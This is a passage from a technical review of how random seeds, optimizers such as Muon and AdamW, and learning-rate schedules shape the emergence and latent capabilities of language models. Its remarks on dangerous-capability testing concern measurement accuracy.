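3. They gave the same prompt to the earlier model but replaced one head's weights with the recorded ones. The head kept its own value vectors, so it produced $S'V$ instead of $SV$, and the rest of the earlier model ran as usual.
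4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the test for every head.
5. They set aside heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token, ranked the others and patched the best 16 together.

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, the token it should copy makes up 5% of the head's output. If patching raises the attention weight on that token to 0.9, its share rises to 90%, but the earlier model still has to turn this signal into the right answer. Patching the 16 heads showed that it could, recovering most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Patching fewer heads recovered less.

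The earlier checkpoint therefore had most of what the skill required and mainly lacked an attention pattern that pointed to the right token. The skill fits the definition of a latent capability, since at most 1,000 more training steps, or 0.7% of the run, would bring it out. But the patch came from a model that already had the skill, and in a copying task, attention to the right token supplies much of the answer. A tester with only the earlier checkpoint would have no such pattern to insert. Baherwani and colleagues also patched only between neighboring checkpoints of the same run, so it is still unknown whether a small model that never learned the skill is equally close to having it.

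They found further support in artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern is known. In one, each output bit depended on whether a particular set of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With 8 of the 16 input bits in each set, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when they biased its attention towards the right bits.

More attention heads helped too. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, which would explain why larger models succeed more reliably. For instance, if each head had a 5% chance of learning a pattern in time, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32. A training recipe might similarly raise the odds of a skill without guaranteeing it.

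### Sudden skills or sudden scores?

An older objection is that many sudden skills come from how researchers grade them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), pointed out that an exact answer requires every token to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens right with probability

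$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

For a five-digit answer, steady progress on single digits looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that as GPT-3 models get larger, their exact accuracy on addition and multiplication seems to jump, while the number of wrong digits falls steadily. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

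The seed experiments answer part of this objection. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

This measure changes smoothly as a model's predictions improve, but the networks still formed two clusters. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they measured the Qwen2.5 models' loss on exam answers, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). However, the 80 models' training loss formed one smooth cluster.

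Baherwani and colleagues' reply is a little weaker. They found that the probability of the correct token also jumps, but probability can hide early progress. A rise from 0.01% to 1% reduces the loss as much as a rise from 1% to 100%, yet the first rise would be almost invisible on an ordinary graph.

Larger models can also improve suddenly on smooth metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 study, measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval, another exam benchmark, by accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) saw a 13-billion-parameter model jump on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens, on both a pass-or-fail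 and a continuous measure.

They also trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, which averaged 26% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. When the prompt left out the lettered options and the text of each answer was scored instead, they averaged 37%. The models had knowledge that didn't show up in the standard format, so a jump in that format may partly reflect learning to choose a letter.

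I think both sides are partly right. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, average accuracy across all seeds rose fairly smoothly with network size, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But individual networks still tended either to have the skill or to lack it, and the individual result matters to a developer who trains only one model.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

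Many measurements barely depend on the seed. Madaan and colleagues' ten models differed only in their starting weights, and their scores typically varied by 0.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.8 on a set of science questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two clear outliers among their 50 runs, both with sudden spikes in training loss. Even the timing of some skills is consistent. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a 2025 study, found little variation across three seeds in when models developed induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

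Models with similar scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models of the same size question by question and found agreement of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Pretraining loss is the easiest result to compare. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, a 2026 study, trained a 125-million-parameter model with four optimizers, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.006 for every optimizer. The average loss was 3.350 for AdamW and 3.300 for NorMuon, a variant of Muon, and the four optimizers ranked in the same order for every seed.

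Fine-tuning can be far noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks improving their data to make models reason better in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

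To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they calculate that each recipe needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. Applying the same formula to the optimizer losses gives a sense of the difference:

| Comparison | Spread across seeds ($\sigma$) | Difference ($\Delta$) | Runs per recipe |
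|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, AdamW and NorMuon | 0.006 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Loss, NorMuon and its schedule-free version | 0.006 | 0.018 | 3 |
| Greek benchmark, largest effect | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 11 |
| Greek benchmark, a smaller effect | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | 40 |

These numbers are rough because three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread. The formula also assumes that results follow a single bell curve, which poorly describes a skill that a model either has or lacks.

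For such skills, the natural comparison is the number of runs that succeed. Suppose a skill appears in 3 of 10 runs with the old recipe and in 7 of 10 with the new one. Fisher's exact test asks how often luck alone would divide the 10 successes so unevenly. If the recipes were equally good, the chance that exactly $k$ of the successes would fall to the old recipe is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}}$$

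Adding this up for $k$ from 0 to 3 gives 16,526/184,756, or 8.9%. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.18. The observed difference, 30% against 70%, could therefore be due to chance or to a large real effect, and ten runs each are too few to tell which. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 70%, an experiment of this size would reach p < 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. Reaching it 90% of the time would take about 35 runs each. The same proportions in 20 runs each, 6 successes against 14, would give a p-value of 0.026.

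Few researchers have the compute to repeat large training runs with different random seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) mostly used three seeds at up to 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such repetition as uncommon at that scale. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and spent the compute on tuning settings instead. That is reasonable when measuring loss, but not when measuring a single skill. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 2026 study of 3-billion-parameter models, repeated one comparison with three seeds. The gains on every category of ordinary task stayed positive, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

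Reinforcement learning adds another source of luck. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes two runs that started from the same early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model and used the same recipe but different random seeds. Their rewards during training were nearly identical. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one run improved substantially, while the other barely improved with one try per problem and got worse with 32 tries. This did not happen when reinforcement learning started from a later checkpoint, after 10 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 4 billion.

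Randomness in the test can also produce apparent gains. *Phantom Gains* (2026) took a common measure of how many new problems a model has learned to solve, applied it to a model that hadn't trained at all, and got a rate of 0.280. It recommends including an untrained control in every comparison and using at least three training seeds.

A frontier developer typically has one full-scale run of each recipe. Suppose two recipes each produce a skill half the time. In a single run of each, there is a one-in-four chance that the new recipe succeeds and the old one fails, which would look as if the new recipe had unlocked the skill. A comparison of 20 such skills would produce five of these false unlockings on average. Luck should matter less for skills well within a large model's reach, because success becomes more reliable with size. It probably matters most for skills that are only just becoming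 possible, and at the frontier nobody has repeated runs for those skills.

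## Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Models with the same loss don't always have the same abilities. Small networks trained on artificial tasks can differ clearly in what they can do at equal loss. In language models, the optimizer can change the internal signals at equal loss, but there is little evidence so far that this changes their abilities. If loss did determine abilities, a better recipe would only save compute, and testers could treat two models with equal loss as interchangeable.

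### Different routes to the same loss

Pascanu and colleagues make the theoretical case that the optimizer helps determine which low point of the loss a network reaches. Networks at different low points could compute different functions even if their loss is equal. Early skeptics of neural networks worried that training would get stuck at a poor low point. When large networks turned out to train well, researchers came to think of the loss as nearly convex, or shaped like a single bowl. But training would also go well if the loss had many low points of about the same depth.

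Pascanu and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in a row, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the one they examined most closely had 100 units, or about 80,000 weights. They tuned SGD (gradient descent on small random batches), AdamW and Shampoo separately, started each optimizer from the same weights and repeated the comparison ten times. The Shampoo networks ended up with the best average accuracy across the three versions. Training on each version stopped according to the test error on that version, so they attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting of earlier versions.

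Their explanation is that SGD and AdamW treat each weight separately, while Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Shampoo should therefore avoid unnecessary weight changes that disturb what the network has already learned. The network trained with Shampoo also had internal signals with a lower effective rank, meaning they occupied fewer independent directions and left more room for later tasks.

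This benefit may not carry over to language models, because pretraining mixes subjects together instead of presenting them one after another. Also, in Ruan and colleagues' small language model, Muon, another matrix-based optimizer, raised the rank instead of lowering it.

Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that changing a model's architecture could achieve anything an optimizer can. They don't dispute this, but point out that someone working with a large pretrained model can no longer choose the architecture but can still choose the optimizer.

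In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models with equal loss. They trained the models to fill in missing words in text generated by either a random grammar or OPT, an existing language model. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar, and train models until they almost reached it. Even at this loss, larger models adapted better to other tasks than smaller ones, and longer training improved adaptation after the loss had stopped falling.

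They also considered a look-up table that gives exactly the right probability for every possible missing word, and so has a perfect loss. A simple classifier did worse using those probabilities than using a trained model's internal signals. Two models can therefore make the same predictions but differ in how useful their internal signals are for later training.

Among the models that reached the lowest possible loss, those that adapted best were at flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss least. Liu and colleagues prove that SGD tends towards such minima in this setting. However, their alternative training method added an objective designed to make the model worse at other tasks, so they didn't compare ordinary optimizers with each other. They also note that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would currently take too much computation.

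*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared ordinary optimizers on tasks where a network could either find a general rule or learn each case separately. In one task, two-layer transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The researchers then tested them on steps of −2, as in 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly.

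In another task, a linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training examples perfectly, but only the SGD network also got the other 35 combinations right.

Dragutinović and colleagues' explanation is that with SGD, a network learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later, so it passes through simple solutions. With Muon, it learns all the patterns at once, which is faster, but the network can more easily end up with a separate solution for each case.

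Muon's disadvantage depends on the data, though. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the answer, then tested them without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon if the pixel had been dim during training, but worse if it had been bright. Batch size matters too. In the simple matrix problems of *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), a simplified Muon learned all patterns in parallel on the full dataset, but with small batches it learned the stronger ones first.

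The biggest limitation is the choice of SGD for the comparison. Researchers don't yet know how to train large language models with SGD, because the runs become unstable. These experiments show that two optimizers can produce different abilities at the same training loss, but they give little evidence of whether AdamW and Muon, the optimizers developers choose between, do too.

### How much of its width does a model use?

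In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) looked for differences in the feed-forward layers of small language models. These layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each layer expands a token's vector into a larger set of $D$ numbers, transforms them and compresses them back to the original size. A larger $D$, or width, lets the layer hold more information, but only if the numbers vary independently.

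To measure this, they calculated how much the signals vary along each of $D$ independent directions and expressed each amount as a share $p_i$ of the total. From these shares they derived two ranks:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad R_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If four directions have equal shares, both ranks are 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the soft rank is 2.6 and the hard rank is 1.9, because the hard rank gives less weight to minor directions.

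Jha and Reagen then trained a model of about 160 million parameters at eight different widths and fitted the curve

$$R \propto D^{\beta}$$

Doubling the width doubles the rank if the exponent $\beta$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if $\beta$ is 0. The table shows the exponents for the hard rank, fitted separately for three groups of tokens that each account for about a third of all text.

| Recipe | 30 most common tokens | Next 1,215 | Remaining 49,059 |
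|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 6,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Muon, 6,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| AdamW, 12,000 steps | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Low-rank Dion, 6,000 steps | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

According to these fits, making the layers eight times as wide multiplies the hard rank for the rarest group by about 2.5 with AdamW and 8.3 with Muon. In a model of about 350 million parameters, the exponents for this group were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon. The soft rank depended less on the optimizer. Muon's lead over AdamW is largest in the middle group, although Jha and Reagen emphasize rare tokens. The "rare" group makes up 97.5% of the vocabulary and includes tokens that occur almost once in every 11,400 tokens, so it is a poor guide to rare facts.

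At the largest width in this comparison, AdamW's perplexity was 32.4 and Muon's was 26.2, so their losses weren't equal. To compare optimizers at similar loss, Jha and Reagen trained AdamW for twice as long and compared it with Dion. Like Muon, Dion makes an update's strength more even across directions, but it can restrict the update to a fraction of those directions, here a sixteenth. Their project page, *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws*, reports perplexities of 34.3 for AdamW and 34.2 for Dion at the smallest width, and 28.3 for AdamW and 29.2 for Dion at the largest. Yet the hard-rank exponent across all tokens was 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion.

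This is good evidence that models with similar losses can be organized differently inside, but weaker evidence that one of them has more usable capacity. As models trained for longer with AdamW, their predictions improved at every width, yet the exponent fell from 0.29 to 0.03. The exponent may therefore have little to do with ability. Jha and Reagen say that their ranks "do not fully characterize downstream task behavior", and they didn't test the models on any tasks.

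They also ran each configuration only once and used no warmup, which may have hurt AdamW. AdamW's perplexity after 6,000 steps was better at six times the base width than at eight times, so some of its runs could probably have gone better. A poor learning rate doesn't seem to explain the gap, though, because across the rates they tried, Muon's lowest exponent for the rarest group was still above AdamW's highest valid one.

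### Are rare facts easier to learn with Muon?

Wang and colleagues, who found that Muon did far better than Adam on rarely mentioned people, explain the result by treating some of a transformer's weight matrices as memories. Suppose the vector $e_{s_i}$ stands for a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and $e_{o_i}$ for the answer. A matrix can store $K$ such facts as a sum:

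$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{K} e_{o_i} e_{s_i}^\top$$

If the question vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, multiplying $W$ by one of them gives the matching answer and nothing else. The gradient is a similar sum, but at the start of training each fact's strength in it is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. With plain gradient descent, a fact that occurs 1,000 times as often as another therefore gets an update about 1,000 times as large. Muon evens out these strengths, so both facts get equally large updates.

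If this account is right, Muon should help most in the matrices that store facts, and it does. After 10,000 steps on web text, a 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, lowered the loss only to 3.893. Using Muon only for attention's value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers lowered the loss to 3.586, achieving 94% of the full improvement.

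In the biography experiment, the most common of 32,768 classes had 196,608 question-and-answer pairs, while half the classes had only six each. Muon's advantage on the rare classes again came mainly from the matrices that store facts. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare the models at equal loss. They also used a fairly lenient test, counting an answer as correct if its first token was right.

The advantage may be mostly speed. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, trained a language model with 35 million parameters on six facts about each of 8,192 fictional people. The model had to learn to identify both the type of fact a question asked for, such as a birthplace, and the person it was about. Learning to identify the person took longer because each person appeared far less often than each type of question. Errors about people fell much earlier with Muon than with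 SGD, and AdamW was in between. However, all three optimizers reached similar accuracy after 30,000 steps.

All the people appeared equally often in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether Adam would also catch up on facts that are much rarer than others. If a fact occurs only a few times in the pretraining text, a model that learns it slowly may not learn it from that dataset, even if more repetition would have been enough. Muon's advantage could also shrink in practice, because no optimizer can strengthen a fact that is missing from recent batches.

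Better memory can also be a drawback when some of the training data is corrupted. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment on text in which some sequences were corrupted. The model trained with Muon had the lowest training loss, but it recalled more of the corrupted sequences and fewer of the clean ones than models trained with AdamW or SGD.

Some dangerous knowledge is presumably rare in training data, so a recipe that helps models learn rare facts could make a model more dangerous than its loss or average test scores suggest. This is an inference from experiments on invented biographies, and nobody appears to have tested it. The effect could be small, because carrying out a dangerous procedure takes more than recalling separate facts, and developers can remove some hazardous text before training. Researchers could test this safely by training models with different optimizers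 to the same loss and comparing their knowledge of harmless facts that are as rare as the dangerous ones.

### Measuring disagreement at equal error

To learn how different two models are, researchers have to compare their predictions with each other, not just with the right answers. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, did this for networks that forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They define the distance between models $f$ and $g$ on $N$ held-out cases as

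$$D(f,g) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right)^2}$$

Repeated runs of one recipe also differ by chance, so they trained each combination of network type and optimizer 13 times. They then divided the average distance between models from different optimizers, $C_{AB}$, by the average distance between models from the same optimizer, $W_A$ or $W_B$:

$$R_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{(W_A + W_B)/2}$$

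A ratio of 1 means that changing the optimizer matters no more than rerunning the same recipe. For Adam and Muon, the ratio was 2.08 in simple feed-forward networks, 1.38 in convolutional networks and 1.39 in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

In transformers, the average distance was 0.0461 between two Adam models, 0.0505 between two Muon models and 0.0545 between an Adam model and a Muon model. The distance between models trained with different optimizers was thus only 1.13 times the average of the two same-optimizer distances. Dividing by the larger same-optimizer distance instead lowers the ratio to 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.31. The data for transformers, the type of network behind language models, are therefore consistent with no effect beyond chance.

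In a stricter experiment, Cortesi and colleagues trained networks with different optimizers from identical starting weights and on identical batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as repeated runs of either optimizer. The exception was again Adam and Muon in transformers. The clearest case was SGD and Adam in simple feed-forward networks, where typical errors differed by only 0.00002 but predictions were 0.0593 apart.

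Such disagreement is unusually likely with share prices, which are so noisy that many different forecasts can be about equally good. A simple linear model even beat all the networks. Language has more structure for a model to learn, so the ratios could be lower for language models. An experiment on language models would also need repeated runs of each recipe, since van der Wal and colleagues found that models differing only in their seeds often disagree on individual questions.

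### Looking for differences in language models

A few years ago, the choice among most optimizers seemed to make little difference even to loss. In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum all reached similar losses, and only SGD was clearly worse. The researchers also trained the smallest model four times as long, and the four losses stayed similar. They concluded that developers could choose among the four on practical grounds, such as memory use, but they didn't test Muon.

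They reported only loss, however, and an average over all tokens can miss large differences in rare skills. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million, and a model's probability for the right token rises from 0.01% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by $\ln 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$, but the average loss falls by only

$$10^{-6} \times 8.5 = 0.0000085$$

In the 125-million-parameter models of *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, the loss varied across seeds by up to 0.006. A model would need about 700 such skills to improve its loss by that much. It could also have all 700 and still show no improvement if it predicted common words very slightly worse.

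The broadest searches have found little evidence that optimizers produce such differences in practice. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) plotted language models' losses on various tests against their pretraining or validation losses. The points followed regular curves that depended mostly on the pretraining data. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had "little-to-no impact" on the curves. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore have similar test losses, even if their optimizer settings differ. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues compared six optimizers, Muon's lead over Adam was nearly the same on easy and hard text.

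I think this makes large differences in broad skills unlikely when only the optimizer changes and the loss stays the same. It is weaker evidence about narrow skills, because these studies also average over many tokens. It also leaves open what happens after fine-tuning, since models that make the same predictions can still differ in how well they adapt.

The results on fine-tuning are mixed. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* found little evidence that changing optimizers between pretraining and later training does lasting harm. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which studied models with 30 to 600 million parameters, found that which optimizer performs better after fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.

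## How do schedules and normalization change what later training brings out?

A model usually scores worse before its learning rate is lowered than after, so an early test understates what the finished model can do. The learning-rate schedule also affects results after fine-tuning, but only by about one point in the broadest experiments. Normalization mainly determines whether a large training run stays stable and whether all of the model's layers do useful work. Researchers know much less about its effect on fine-tuning.

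### The schedule and an early scaling law

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that, for the same increase in compute, size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

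Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the losses partway through. The learning rate is still high at those points, so the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ends there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

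That explanation turned out to be only a small part of the answer. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the older law and correct its problems one at a time. They described the best model size for a compute budget $C$ as

$$N \propto C^a$$

With an exponent of 0.5, model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate, while a higher exponent favors larger models. The table shows the results on one collection of web text.

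| Correction | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| None (older law reproduced) | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer and batch size instead of matching the decay | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03. The warmup mattered more, because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warmup for every model, and for the smaller ones it lasted about as long as the ideal training run, or longer. Decay lowered the loss substantially for small and large budgets alike, so the best model size hardly changed. Testing models partway through a schedule can therefore give scores that are clearly too low but still rank the models almost correctly.

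### Why the loss drops at the end of training

With a cosine schedule, a developer has to fix the length of a run in advance. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), this schedule gives the best loss only if its length matches the run. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule instead. The learning rate climbs to a peak $\eta_{\max}$, stays there for most of training and falls at the end. If the warmup ends at step $T_w$, the decay begins at step $T_s$ and training ends at step $T$, a simple version is

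$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_s \\ \eta_{\max}\,(T-t)/(T-T_s) & T_s < t \le T \end{cases}$$

The developer can keep training at a constant learning rate for as long as the budget allows. The developer can also copy the model at any point and lower the learning rate only for the copy.

The loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply as the rate decays. Researchers often explain this by comparing the loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the floor, but noise in each batch keeps pushing it up the sides until a lower rate lets it settle.

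A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. For plain gradient descent in a steep direction with curvature $h$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise raises the average loss by

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

If $h$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, this is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. If the valley floor has a curvature of 0.001, the higher rate covers 63% of the distance to the lowest point in 10,000 steps, while the lower rate covers only 10%. Part of the higher rate's progress stays hidden until the rate comes down.

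Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found support for this picture in a language model with 210 million parameters. They copied the model before the learning rate decayed and finished training each copy on different data. Averaging the copies' weights gave a better model than a typical copy, as one would expect if the copies had ended up on different sides of the same valley. Keeping the learning rate high for longer made the copies differ more, while lowering it early left them further from the best solution. A single longer run on the same total data still beat all the averages.

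### Testing before the decay

The jump also occurs in full-size training runs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from a Japanese project, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. Each trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. Average scores rose gradually until the decay, which began after about 10 trillion tokens and took up only the last 4% of training. Scores then rose sharply, especially on GSM8K and a set of multi-step reasoning tasks. The developers had switched to text with more mathematics and code at 6.3 trillion tokens, so the new text alone doesn't explain the timing of the jump.

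*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from Nvidia, gives a rough idea of how much an early test underestimates a model. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints removes much of the noise without further training. While the learning rate was constant, the averaged models scored two to four points higher than ordinary checkpoints, and the gap narrowed as the rate decayed. *WSM* (2025) proposes replacing the decay with this kind of averaging.

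Small experiments measure the gain less reliably. In *IMU-1* (2026), the training loss was 3.188 without decay, 3.125 when the decay took up the last 20% of training, and 3.234 with a 10% decay, which is worse than no decay. If the valley picture is right, a short decay shouldn't do harm, so random variation between runs may be about as large as the effect.

A checkpoint from the constant phase is a poor substitute for the finished model when testing for dangerous capabilities, and the missing performance takes little compute to obtain. The LLM-jp developers finished copies of their 8-billion-parameter model by lowering the learning rate over 100,000 steps, or about 0.2 trillion tokens. For the last copy in the first phase of training, this used 3% as many tokens as the training up to that point and took roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP. Someone with an unfinished checkpoint could do the same, so the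 extra performance counts as a latent capability.

Whether an early test ranks recipes correctly depends on what differs between them. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that learning-rate decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmups of different lengths. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change during training. The ranking of weight-decay settings can change too. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a model with 162 million parameters had weight decay for only the first 7,000 of 16,000 updates. Its loss was 0.024 higher than that of a model without weight decay at update 8,000, but 0.037 lower by update 14,400.

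### Does skipping the decay help fine-tuning?

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the decay makes the fine-tuned model worse, even though it improves the base model. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using either a constant learning rate after warmup or one of several decaying schedules. Some models also went through mid-training, an intermediate stage on higher-quality text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

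The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. A positive loss difference means worse predictions, and the other differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Tasks before fine-tuning | Tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
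| 8B, mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant learning rate was worse on every measure before fine-tuning, but better after it in all six comparisons. Each gain is small enough that a different random seed might have reversed it, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains in all six.

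Yano and colleagues explain the result by sharpness, which they define as the trace of the Hessian $H$, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around a model's weights. This has a simple interpretation. If small random changes $\varepsilon$ of variance $\gamma^2$ hit every weight, the expected damage is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\varepsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

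Models trained with a decaying learning rate were two to three times as sharp, so the same random change to their weights would do two to three times as much damage. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a flatter model should lose less of what it already knows. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71, but that is based on only a few models. The changes from fine-tuning aren't random, so the formula is only a rough guide to how much a model loses.

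A simpler, partial explanation may be that the learning rate often falls during fine-tuning, which can remove the noise left in the weights by training at a constant rate. This would explain why the constant-rate models catch up, but not why they end up doing better.

Some evidence points the other way. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, a log from a project that trains open language models in public, records that lowering the learning rate further at the end of pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. Below a certain rate, however, the loss began to rise. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* describes logits exploding late in the decay and a remedy called z-loss, which discourages large logits by penalizing the square of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Marin was trying to improve one model, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the best schedule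 depends on the rest of the recipe.

Yano and colleagues recommend that developers release models trained without learning-rate decay because such models adapt better. A model released this way would score lower than a conventional one before fine-tuning but outperform it afterward.

### Can a model train for too long?

More pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and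 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as the version with 1.5 trillion tokens.

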